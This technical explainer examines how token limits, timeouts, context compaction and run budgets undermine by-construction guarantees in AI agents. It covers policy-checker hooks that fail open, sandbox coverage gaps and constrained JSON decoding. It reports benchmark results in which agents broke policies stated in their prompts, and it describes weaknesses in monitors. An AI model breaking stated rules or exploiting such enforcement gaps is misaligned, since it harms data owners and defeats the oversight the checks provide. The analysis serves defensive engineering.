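# How token limits, timeouts and context limits break safety guarantees in AI agents

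## What a by-construction guarantee promises, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through an ordinary computer program. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or cancel bookings. Models make mistakes and attackers can mislead them, so developers often add mechanisms that should make certain mistakes impossible. Some force every output into a set format, and others block forbidden actions. These mechanisms offer by-construction guarantees, meaning that whatever produces or admits an output or action also enforces the guarantee, whether or not the model behaves well.

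Agents also work under limits, such as a maximum response length, a timeout on each tool call and sometimes a budget for the whole run. A cut-off is any point at which a limit ends an output, a check or a run before it is complete. A cut-off can make a guarantee false even if the machinery worked as designed until then. A theory developed in the 1980s for concurrent programs distinguishes the guarantees that a cut-off can break from those it can't, and it applies to agents with little change.

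### The agent loop and its limits

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. The scaffold, the program around the model, does everything else in an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request, usually in the data format JSON, for the scaffold to run a named function with given arguments. The scaffold runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call.

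The AI company Anthropic illustrates the same cycle for its Claude models with the task of fixing failing tests. In the first turn, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn is a sentence reporting success.

Many scaffolds add a policy checker between the request and the execution, a program that decides whether a proposed action may run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can install one as a "hook" that runs before each tool call. If the hook refuses the call, the tool doesn't run and the model gets a rejection message instead of the result.

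Limits act at five places in this loop. While the model is writing, the output limit caps the number of tokens in one response. Developers often set it through a parameter named max_tokens. Each response has a stop reason, a field that records why the writing ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists values for a natural finish, a tool call and hitting max_tokens, among others. A response that hits max_tokens may contain an incomplete tool call. It still comes back as a successful response, so the scaffold has to check the stop reason to detect the cutoff.

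The next limit is the check timeout, which applies while the policy checker is deciding. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the defaults for most events: 600 seconds for a check that runs a shell command, 30 for one that prompts a model once, and 60 for one that starts a second agent. If a check returns no answer, the scaffold can either block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Claude Code lets developers choose, but by default the action proceeds on most events when a command hook crashes.

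The tool then runs under a timeout. Codex's shell tool, for example, accepts a timeout with every command. When the timeout expires, the scaffold stops waiting, and the command may or may not have done its work.

When the result goes back into the prompt, it takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including both input and output. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request and fill the window. Scaffolds usually respond with compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process.

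The run budget caps the number of turns or the money spent across the whole loop. In the test-fixing job, a cap of two turns would end the run after the reading and before the edit. Spending can exceed a money cap because the scaffold can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives. The excess can include the cost of that one response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop.

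### Requests and guarantees

The easiest way to keep an agent from doing something is to write the rule into its prompt, but whether the agent complies then depends on the model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), some models followed a regulation in the prompt almost regardless of its phrasing. Others complied less when it was worded as information rather than an order, and benchmark scores did not predict which models would do so. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding the policy to the prompt cut the average violation rate in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the policy included, rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The benchmark deliberately withholds some of the facts a model would need, so some of the remaining violations probably reflect missing information rather than disobedience. The distinction likely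 matters little to the owner of the data.

With a policy checker, the model can propose any action, and a separate program decides whether to allow it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this approach on an airline customer service benchmark. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including requests that the airline's written policy forbids. With the small, older model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error. The researchers then placed four short deterministic programs, or gates, in front of the tools that change the database. One gate, for instance, reads the reservation and refuses a cancellation that the fare rules don't permit. With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a rerun with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same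 gain. Task success with the stronger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not rerun that test.

The same experiment shows the limits of this guarantee. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage allowance gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A deterministic gate gives the same answer each time, but that answer can be wrong. Blocking a bad action also doesn't complete the task. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the blocked action. They also built the gates to fail open, so if a gate crashes, the call goes through.

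Format constraints are even less like requests. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would make it impossible to finish with a valid output, so the model can't write the forbidden text, even as a proposal.

These guarantees form a scale, with prompt rules at the weak end, policy checkers in the middle and format constraints at the strong end. Moving up the scale removes the need for the model to be willing to follow the rule, but other assumptions remain. *Enforceable Security Policies*, published by the computer scientist Fred Schneider in 2000, sets out several of them for programs that watch another program and stop it before it breaks a rule. Every relevant step must reach the monitor, the monitor must have enough control to stop the program, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Agents easily fall short of the first requirement. According to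 Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Token limits, timeouts and context limits add the assumptions that the output is finished, the tool answers, the check returns in time and the rule is still in the context.

### Safety, liveness and beginnings

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state is treated as repeating forever. A property is the set of sequences considered acceptable.

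A safety property stipulates that nothing bad happens. The bad thing has to be irremediable, so that once it has occurred no continuation can make the run acceptable again. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states and β for an arbitrary infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A liveness property stipulates that something good eventually happens. No beginning, however unpromising, rules it out. With α for any finite beginning, P is a liveness property if

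for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"The program never deletes the backup" is a safety property, and "the program eventually replies" is a liveness property. Many requirements are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which means that a program finishes with the right answer. It combines partial correctness, which means the program never finishes with a wrong answer, with termination, which means it finishes. A mechanism can fully guarantee partial correctness without doing anything to ensure termination.

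Schneider later concluded that a monitor that can only observe a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. His argument depends on the possibility that a run is cut off. Suppose a complete run is acceptable but one of its beginnings, taken alone, is not. The monitor can't predict the rest of the run, which might end at that point, before the part that would make it acceptable. The monitor must therefore forbid that beginning, and the acceptable run along with it. A policy avoids this only if it is prefix-closed, meaning that if it holds for a whole run, it also holds for every beginning of that run.

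A prefix-closed property therefore survives any cut-off, whichever limit causes it and whenever it happens. If the full run would have satisfied the property, so does the shortened run, because it is a prefix of the full run.

An output limit can break a guarantee that output is well-formed. A JSON object ends with a closing brace, so if the limit cuts the text off before that brace, the result is not a JSON object. Constrained decoding ensures that partial output can always be completed into well-formed output, but completing it takes more tokens, which the limit may not allow. A rule such as "the output contains no digits" would still hold after truncation, since deleting the end of a text never adds a digit.

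Paired obligations, in which one kind of event must eventually be followed by another, fail in the same way. Alpern and Schneider discuss them as "leads-to" properties. Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything except serving that customer next, but it can't make the shop serve the customer, because the shop can just stop.

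Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this result to agents whose actions can't be undone, using the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation exists. If it allows the payment and the run ends before the confirmation, it can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also stops an agent that would have confirmed. Ray notes that a more powerful monitor could hold the payment and release it when the confirmation arrives. This works only where a delayed action is as good as an immediate one.

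### The alarm, the repair and the valve

Suppose an agent that looks after a building has to switch an alarm off, repair a device, and switch the alarm on again. Its instructions include three rules: it must never open a certain valve, it must repair the device only while the alarm is off, and the alarm must be on at the end. The agent makes no mistakes, but a limit may end the run between any two actions.

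| The run stops after | Valve never opened | Repair only with alarm off | Alarm on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| no action | holds | holds | holds |
| switching the alarm off | holds | holds | fails |
| repairing the device | holds | holds | fails |
| switching the alarm on | holds | holds | holds |

The first two rules are prefix-closed, and a policy checker can enforce both by looking at the run so far and the next proposed action. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), appends each proposed tool call to the record of the run and tests whether the result still complies, so it can reject a call made before a required login. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates such monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but adds that their guarantees reach only one step or a short way ahead.

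The complete run satisfies the third rule, but stopping it at either of two earlier points would break the rule. Checking each action more carefully wouldn't fix this, because each action was permissible when the agent took it. Delaying the first action until the last one is ready wouldn't help either, because the alarm has to be off during the repair.

Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce a real-time deadline, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. This is true even though a deadline such as "the alarm is never off for more than ten minutes" is a safety property, because there is an identifiable moment at which it breaks. If the run ends after the repair but before the agent turns the alarm back on, the ten minutes pass with no agent there to act. Counting the agent's steps instead of minutes makes the rule enforceable but rather pointless,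 because a stopped agent takes no more steps and so never breaks the rule, even if the alarm stays off.

Another rewording is easy to mistake for the original: "if the agent finishes its job, the alarm is on". This is partial correctness again. It still holds when the run is cut off after the repair, even though the alarm is off, because the agent never finished its job. The question for any guarantee is therefore whether it holds at every point where the run can stop, or only at the end.

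## How an output limit breaks a format guarantee

Constrained decoding ensures that an unfinished output can still be completed in the required format, but the output limit can cut it off first. The large providers offer constrained decoding under the name "structured outputs". Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose the output-limit exception in their current documentation, but some distance below the format guarantee.

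### From schema to mask

A developer first writes a schema, which lists the fields a JSON object should have, their types, and which are required. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses a small schema as an example, with one required field, `value`, which must contain a number.

The provider converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building the texts that fit the schema. Unlike simpler pattern matchers, such a grammar can describe brackets nested to any depth. OpenAI does the conversion on the first request with a new schema and keeps the result, so that request is slower than later ones.

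At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws the next token from all of them. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of the others to zero. At the start of OpenAI's example, `{` and `{"` are both legal. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace isn't. Engineers call this filter the mask, and the software recomputes it after every token. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give a formula for the masked probabilities. With x for the prompt, y for the output so far and M(y) for the set of legal next tokens, it amounts to

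P_G(t | x, y) = P(t | x, y) / Σ_{v ∈ M(y)} P(v | x, y) if t ∈ M(y), and 0 otherwise.

The division scales the surviving probabilities back up so that they add to one.

Finding M(y) is difficult because tokens don't always match the units of the grammar. One token can hold a whole unit (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several (`}]`). Decoders usually handle this in two stages. A lexer groups characters into units such as numbers and brackets, and a parser, which tracks open brackets on a stack, decides whether the sequence of units can still lead to valid output. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* with a grammar for sums. After `1`, the decoder allows `+` because the model could go on to write `1+2`. It blocks `)` because no bracket is open, but allows it after `(1`.

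### Completable is not complete

Bhat and colleagues state the mask condition exactly. Let V* be the set of all finite token sequences, L the set of texts that the grammar accepts, and detok the function that turns tokens into characters. A beginning w is viable if something could follow it to make a valid text:

viable(w) ⇔ there is a u ∈ V* such that detok(wu) ∈ L.

The decoder allows an ordinary token v after w exactly when viable(wv) holds. It applies a stricter test to the token that ends the output, allowing it only when detok(w) ∈ L, which means the text is already complete.

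Bhat and colleagues proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that a decoder called GreatGramma meets both conditions, given some assumptions about the vocabulary, the grammar and whitespace. But developers can't assume that a decoder's mask is correct. The work exposed a bug that could let the published design accept the end token partway through a unit. Bhat and colleagues also cite earlier findings that some optimised decoders produced text outside the grammar, blocked legal tokens or never finished preparing the grammar.

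Even a correct mask guarantees less than a valid output. The empty text is viable as long as the grammar accepts anything at all, and each token that the decoder allows keeps the text viable. By induction, the output is viable after any number of tokens. If the model then chooses the end token, the output has passed the stricter test and is complete. If a limit of N tokens ends the output instead, nothing has applied that test. The developer knows only that some u would have completed the text, and the condition puts no bound on the length of u. A guarantee of completion within the limit would need a second clause:

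there is a u ∈ V* such that detok(wu) ∈ L and |u| ≤ N − |w|.

Ordinary constrained decoding doesn't check the second clause, though *TruncProof* (2026) and *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describe decoders that account for the remaining tokens.

In OpenAI's example, suppose the tokens are `{"`, `value`, `":`, `12` and `}`, and the output limit is four tokens. The result is `{"value":12`. Every token was legal, but a JSON parser will reject the text because the final `}` is missing. The number may also be incomplete, since 12 could be the first two digits of 1200.

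A higher output limit makes incomplete output less frequent, but can't rule it out if the grammar allows strings, lists or whitespace of unlimited length, because a model can then write legal tokens forever. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the mask enforces the safety property that the text can always be continued to a valid ending. Reaching that ending is a liveness property, which the mask doesn't enforce. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining models' output, calls constrained decoding sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. A decoder that never finishes a string would meet this definition, so soundness is a form of partial correctness.

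### What the providers promise

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advertises results that are "Always valid: No JSON parsing errors", but lists three exceptions. Output that reaches max_tokens may be incomplete and not match the schema, and the developer should then retry with a higher limit. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If a field must contain a value from a fixed list, the capitalisation may differ from the list, so that "Conversation topic 3" comes back as "Conversation Topic 3". A scaffold can detect the first two exceptions by checking the stop reason, but not the third, because the response ends normally.

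In 2024, OpenAI promised valid output if the model didn't refuse and the response had not been "prematurely interrupted", as shown by the finish reason (OpenAI's name for the stop reason). The same announcement lists max_tokens among the limitations. At the top of its current guide, OpenAI makes a stronger promise, that the model "will always generate responses that adhere" to the schema. It mentions the token limit later, under edge cases.

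OpenAI's guide includes sample code for a looser option called JSON mode, and the code handles several kinds of interruption. A response can run out of tokens, a content filter can halt it, or the model can write a stop sequence, a string that the developer has chosen to end the response. In the last case, the finish reason is "stop", the same as for a response that finished naturally, so a developer who uses stop sequences has to check the text as well as the finish reason.

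In *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025), Google announced responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema" and stated no conditions. In its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, Google describes the output as syntactically correct JSON and tells developers to validate the values inside it. The listed limitations cover unsupported schema features and schemas that are too large, and neither they nor the best practices mention the output limit. A developer who follows this advice would check for wrong values in well-formed JSON but might not check for JSON that stops halfway.

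### Where the tokens go

An output limit can leave less room for the answer than the developer expects. *Gemini Batch API invalid JSON when finish_reason is MAX_TOKENS*, a user report on Google's developer forum, describes a request with a schema and a limit of 8,192 output tokens. The JSON came back cut off, with MAX_TOKENS as the stop reason. According to the token counts in the post, the model used 2,168 tokens for reasoning and 6,010 for the answer, a total just 14 short of the limit. Reasoning evidently counted against the limit, since the answer alone was 2,182 tokens below it. Reasoning used 26.5% of the limit and left 6,024 tokens for the JSON.

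This is one user's account of one response, and the post doesn't show how long the finished JSON would have been, so it might have exceeded 8,192 tokens even without the reasoning. The user also suspected that the model sometimes exceeds its limit, but these figures don't support that. A developer choosing a limit can often estimate the length of the answer from the schema and some examples, but the length of the reasoning depends on the model and probably varies between requests. A 6,500-token answer fits within a limit of 8,192 tokens, but not if the model first uses 2,168 tokens for reasoning.

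Another user report, *OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace*, comes from OpenAI's developer forum. The schema had only two fields. On some calls, the model wrote the first field, `{"flow":"hmc"`, and then spaces, tabs and line breaks without closing the object. The parser reached the end of the text at line 43,114. The user saw the same problem with three other OpenAI models. The post gives no finish reason, so it's unclear which limit ended the output.

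JSON's grammar allows any amount of whitespace between a value and the comma or brace after it, and a valid ending remained available after every line break. A correct mask would therefore have let all 43,000 lines through. The proof by Bhat and colleagues even relies on the assumption that whitespace can go between any two units without affecting the parser.

OpenAI warns of a similar problem in JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. Without an instruction in the prompt to write JSON, the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. As a precaution, the API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the context.

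The masking formula suggests why this happens. Suppose the model gives 90% of the probability to tokens that the grammar forbids, 6% to a line break and 4% to a comma. After masking, the line break has 60% and the comma 40%. Tuccio and colleagues point out that the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one. The forum user had also set the temperature to zero, which normally makes the software pick the most probable token every time. If a line break ranks first among the legal tokens at one step, it may well rank first at the next. This is a guess about the forum case, but it would explain how such a simple schema could fail. *TruncProof* reports a milder form of the problem, in which models with a tight token limit waste tokens on whitespace meant to make the JSON readable.

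### Failure rates with the constraint switched on

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, measured how often constrained output could be parsed. They gave small and medium-sized open models school mathematics problems and letter puzzles. When the format constraint was on and the model had to reason inside the JSON, in a field before the answer, parse rates for the mathematics problems ranged from 88.4% to 100%, depending on the model. When the model reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to a short JSON answer at the end, they ranged from 99.6% to 100%.

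The researchers don't explain the remaining failures, but truncation is the most likely cause. They capped reasoning at 600 tokens, and if the reasoning is inside the JSON, reaching that cap cuts off the JSON too. Qwen3.5-2B, the model with the 88.4% rate, also wrote the longest JSON outputs of the six models with published token counts, averaging about 243 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also argue mathematically that format constraints guarantee the format, but their derivation considers only final answers of a fixed length, so it doesn't cover answers that end before reaching that length.

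The results were worse on larger schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents into JSON, for a total of 210 attempts. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest. With the schema only in the prompt, 107 outputs were valid. With the providers' structured output modes, which are meant to guarantee validity, 77 were valid.

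Ferguson and colleagues suggest that output limits contributed. A model that is running out of room can skip fields or write "null" if the schema is only a request. If a grammar enforces the schema, the model has to write every required field before it can close the object. They didn't test this explanation directly. One schema for financial reports had 369 fields and needed about 24,400 tokens per document, and no model produced valid output for it with or without a grammar.

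However, most of the drop occurred because every provider rejected the résumé schema in structured mode. That schema had yielded 26 valid outputs when it was in the prompt, so its rejection accounts for 26 of the net loss of 30.

### Limits on building the grammar

Providers reject some schemas because compiling them can take too long or produce too large a grammar. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools (tools whose arguments the grammar constrains) per request. The strict schemas in a request can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type, counted across all of them. A request within these limits can still fail if the compiled grammar exceeds internal size limits or takes more than 180 seconds to compile.

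Optional parameters make a grammar harder to compile because each can be present or absent. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and 24 allow almost 17 million. A grammar needn't list every combination separately, but Anthropic estimates that each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. It also says that parameters with several types make the work of compiling grow exponentially.

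OpenAI permits up to 5,000 object properties, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 fixed values per schema. Google warns only that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a forum user complains that this is too vague and that developers have to find the limit by trial and error. Researchers' own compilers also hit limits. *DConstrain* (2026) tested one on JSONSchemaBench, a large collection of real-world schemas. Resource limits, mainly memory and a 180-second timeout, kept the compiler from processing 274 schemas, or 4.8% of the collection. Another 789 used features that the compiler didn't support.

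These limits at least fail closed: the developer gets an error instead of an output, usually while still building the agent. But working around the error makes the guarantee cover less. Anthropic first suggests making only critical tools strict and relying on "Claude's natural adherence" for simpler ones. If an agent has 35 tools, at most 20 can be strict in one request. For the other 15, the format of the arguments depends on whether the model follows the schema, much as it would a rule in a prompt. The developer wanted every tool call to fit its schema, but only finished calls to the 20 strict tools are guaranteed to, apart from capitalisation. The developer also has to decide in advance which tools are critical, and an attacker or a confused model may misuse the others.

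Even for strict tools, Anthropic's grammars can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number. If a schema caps a refund at 100, most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove the cap from the schema they send and mention it in the field's description instead, which the model may ignore. Helpers that validate responses still check the number afterwards, so they can detect an excessive refund before the scaffold acts on it. A developer who uses a helper without that check is relying on the model to follow the description.

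Anthropic also recommends making optional parameters required where possible. This shrinks the grammar, but every call must then include every parameter, and the longer output is more likely to hit the limit. OpenAI's schemas must mark all fields as required, with "null" standing in for a missing value. Keeping parameters optional is also risky, because Anthropic's models write the required fields first. A truncated call can therefore contain every required field and still lack an optional one, such as a flag that turns a deletion into a trial run.

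## Decoders that count the tokens they have left

Ordinary constrained decoding allows a token if a valid ending of any length could follow it. A decoder that also counts tokens allows a token only if the shortest valid ending after it fits within the remaining output limit. The limit then can't cut the output off in the middle of an object, but it can still force the model to leave things out of an answer that looks finished.

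### The stricter mask

The decoder needs to know the distance to acceptance, which is the number of tokens in the shortest ending that would make the text valid. With w for the text so far and the other symbols as before, the distance is

d(w) = min { |u| : u ∈ V* and detok(wu) ∈ L },

or infinity if no ending exists. With an output limit of N tokens, the decoder allows a token v after w exactly when

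d(wv) ≤ N − |w| − 1.

The right-hand side is the number of tokens left once the model has written v. The ordinary mask requires only that d(wv) be finite.

Suppose the shortest ending fits in the remaining tokens, so that d(w) ≤ N − |w|. If the text is unfinished, the first token of that ending passes the test, so the model always has at least one token to choose from. Whichever allowed token it chooses, the shortest ending from there still fits. When no tokens remain, d(w) must be zero, so the text is complete. The argument requires the shortest valid output to fit within the limit.

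In Alpern and Schneider's terms, finishing within N tokens is a safety property, because any violation occurs at an identifiable token. Token limits differ from the real-time deadlines that Schneider's monitor cannot enforce, because the count increases only when the model writes a token. The decoder can also steer the text towards an ending instead of just halting it.

As an example, take a clean-up tool that deletes every file except those on a list. The model is about to write `{"keep":{"ids":[7,8,9]}}`. If each bracket, comma, colon, quoted name and number is one token, that takes 15 tokens, and the limit is 12. The first seven tokens, `{"keep":{"ids":[`, pass the test easily. After that it starts to matter:

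| Position | Candidate token | Tokens left after it | Shortest ending after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | `7` | 4 | `]}}` (3 tokens) | allowed |
| 9 | `,` | 3 | `8]}}` (4 tokens) | blocked |
| 9 | `]` | 3 | `}}` (2 tokens) | allowed |
| 10 | `}` | 2 | `}` (1 token) | allowed |
| 11 | `}` | 1 | none needed | allowed |

The output `{"keep":{"ids":[7]}}` is valid and fits the limit, but the tool will delete files 8 and 9 because the list omits them. An ordinary constrained decoder would have stopped at `{"keep":{"ids":[7,8,9`, which no parser accepts, so the tool would have deleted nothing.

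### Adding up the cheapest ending

Searching for the shortest ending after every candidate token would be far too slow, since vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens. *TruncProof* avoids the search by using an LL(1) parser, which reads from left to right, looks only one unit ahead and never backtracks. Not every context-free grammar has such a parser, but JSON does. The parser keeps a stack of what must still appear to complete the text. After `{"keep":{"ids":[7`, for example, the stack holds the rest of the list and two closing braces. The decoder can estimate the length of the ending by adding up the number of tokens required for each item on the stack.

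The decoder computes those minimum token counts before decoding starts. For each type of unit, such as a string or a number, it finds the fewest tokens needed to finish the unit from every point inside it. A half-written string, for example, needs only a closing quotation mark. The decoder then finds the fewest tokens that could produce each larger part of the grammar, such as a value or an object. Both calculations use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and together they took about five seconds in the tests.

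At each step, a lexer splits the text into finished units and an unfinished remainder. The parser lists every unit, and every pair of units, that could legally come next. For each candidate token, the decoder adds up the tokens already written, the candidate, the tokens needed to finish the current unit or pair, and the tokens needed to complete what remains on the parser's stack. If the total is within the limit for at least one of the listed sequences, the mask allows the token. JSON has only about 15 types of unit, so the list stays short. With Gemma2-2B, this added 3.9 milliseconds per token to the 21.8 that unconstrained decoding took.

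The *TruncProof* test used 100 tasks in which a model had to turn a written description into a JSON object. It limited each output to 1.1 times the length of the task's reference answer, whereas earlier work on these tasks had allowed 400 tokens, about six times the average reference length. Earlier decoders and unconstrained models produced valid JSON in 1% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and method. TruncProof produced it in 100% of cases with both Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B. These models are small and old, dating from 2024 and 2023, and a stronger model would probably waste fewer tokens. The argument for TruncProof's guarantee holds for any model, whatever probabilities it assigns to tokens.

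Asking for brevity was much less reliable. An instruction to leave out whitespace and keep the JSON compact raised the number of valid outputs from 1 to 8 for the unconstrained Gemma model, but lowered it from 36 to 17 with Outlines, a library for constrained decoding.

### Why the estimate has to err upwards

*Stay Within Your Bounds* extends the method to every context-free grammar. Its decoder, SWYB, represents the grammar as a pushdown automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a stack of unlimited height. An unlimited stack allows infinitely many situations, so no table can list the distance for each. SWYB caps the stack's height and computes distances only for situations under the cap. Computing the distances took 0.29 seconds on average for a JSON schema. For the database language SQL, with up to three nested queries, it took 3 hours and 40 minutes, though the result can be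 reused for every later query.

The estimate, d_H, is never smaller than the true distance. When K tokens remain, SWYB discards any candidate for the next token that would make d_H greater than K − 1. This is safe because if the estimate fits within the remaining tokens, the true shortest ending does too. If the estimate were too low, the decoder could accept a token after which every ending is too long.

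If the estimate is too high, the decoder may block a token that would have worked. Both decoders count the tokens for most of an ending unit by unit, but one token can cover several units. Suppose the vocabulary in the clean-up example also has a single token for `}}`. The shortest ending after the comma is then `8`, `]` and `}}`, which is three tokens rather than four. That fits, so the model could have kept file 8 on the list, but a decoder that counts the two braces separately still blocks the comma. SWYB's stack cap can cause the same kind of error by making the estimate miss a short ending that passes through a taller stack.

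SWYB's main theorem guarantees that every output the decoder returns is valid under the grammar. It also guarantees that the decoder returns at least one output if the estimate for the empty text, d_H(e₀), is at most the output limit T. The second guarantee holds because the decoder always considers the first token of a known ending, even if the model ranks that token very low. If the estimate exceeds T, SWYB reports that it can't certify a completion within the limit. A valid short output might still exist, because a large estimate doesn't imply a large true distance.

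The exact distance can be computed for formats without recursion. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) compiles a schema into a finite automaton and computes the shortest path to an accepting state, counting each whole token as one step. The resulting mask is the least restrictive one that can work, because a model that chose any token it blocks would run out of room. Asadulaev tested the mask with Qwen3.5-2B on six schemas, at 90 limits that left room for some valid output. All 90 outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without this mask. For recursive formats, Asadulaev uses an upper bound that counts bytes instead of tokens. With this bound, 54 of 61 outputs were valid, compared with 2 of 61 without it.

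On Asadulaev's schemas, the exact mask allowed every token that the ordinary mask did until the last 17 to 38 tokens before the limit. An output that finishes before that point is therefore the same as it would have been without the counting.

Diffusion language models, which fill gaps in a text instead of writing it from left to right, have a similar problem. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) describes a decoder that assumes any number of tokens can fill a gap, but the model may have only one. In one failure, the model had to open several branches of a molecule's formula with a single remaining token. The researchers considered tracking the number of tokens left, but this made the constraint much larger, so they had the software fill in the rest of the output automatically.

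### What a higher limit fixes

Raising the output limit is simpler than these methods, and *Stay Within Your Bounds* tests how much it helps. The researchers used the same 100 JSON tasks as the *TruncProof* test, with three newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a limit of 120 tokens, all of SWYB's outputs were valid JSON and fitted their schemas. With other constrained decoders, 88% to 96% of outputs were valid JSON and 77% to 90% fitted their schemas. The researchers then raised the limit for those other decoders to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. The share of outputs that fitted their schemas rose by no more than one percentage point from 512 to 4,096 tokens for any of them.

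The paper attributes this to decoders that keep opening nested objects and lists because nothing signals when to start closing them. That doesn't fit the figures very well. At 512 tokens, 95% to 100% of the outputs were already valid JSON, so nearly all of them had closed every bracket. The remaining failures were mostly finished objects with wrong or missing fields, which a higher token limit can't fix. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, all of the outputs from the decoder SynCode parsed at 512 tokens, but only 83% matched the schema, and both figures were the same at 4,096. A correct mask built from the schema would have prevented those mismatches. SWYB used a grammar built from each schema, which probably explains more of its lead in schema conformance than the token counting does.

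A limit of 512 tokens was therefore enough to remove most truncation on these tasks. SynCode's syntax score with Llama-3.1-8B had been 88% at 120 tokens. A developer who can raise the limit may not need a new decoder for short objects like these. However, a higher limit can slow generation. SynCode's average time per output with the same model rose from 13 seconds at 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096, almost in proportion to the limit, so most outputs evidently continued until they reached it. Since they all still parsed, the excess was probably whitespace after the final brace, which JSON permits.

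SWYB's results on other formats were good but less dramatic. All of its SQL queries were syntactically valid, and 51.5% to 62.8% returned the right answer, depending on the model. That accuracy was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. On formulas that describe plans for drones, its lead in accuracy was 0.6 to 6.9 points. SWYB took about 3.5 to 4 seconds per JSON output, while the fastest constrained decoder took 1 to 1.6 seconds.

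### Valid objects with the wrong contents

The *TruncProof* test also measured how many outputs were identical to the reference answer after parsing. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable allowed token, Outlines on Gemma2-2B produced 36 valid outputs and 22 exact matches. TruncProof eliminated the 64 parse errors, producing 100 valid outputs, but the number of exact matches did not rise, at 21.

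The number of outputs that parsed but didn't match the reference rose from 14 to 79. Some of those can be caught by checking the parsed object against its schema, since the mask in this test enforced only the general grammar of JSON. The published percentages allow a fuller breakdown of the 100 tasks:

| Decoder (Gemma2-2B) | Doesn't parse | Parses but breaks the schema | Fits the schema but differs from the reference | Matches the reference |
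|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, greedy | 64 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Token counting, greedy | 0 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| Token counting, beam search | 0 | 15 | 48 | 37 |
| Token counting, tree search | 0 | 14 | 28 | 58 |

Even with a schema check, the number of errors that get through rises from 11 to 41 under greedy decoding. Because scoring requires an exact match, some of the 41 may differ from the reference only in wording that a person would accept. But the limit is so close to the length of the reference that many of them probably lost something that mattered.

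Asadulaev printed the output for one task at several token limits. The task was to extract the details of a conference with three attendees, and the full answer took 75 tokens. At a limit of 48, the attendee list held one person, named "Dr.". At 32, the attendee list, venue, city and country were empty, and the date was "2026-11-". At 24, the date was empty too. All of these objects were valid. Without the rule, a limit of 40 cut the text off inside the first attendee's name, and the parser rejected it.

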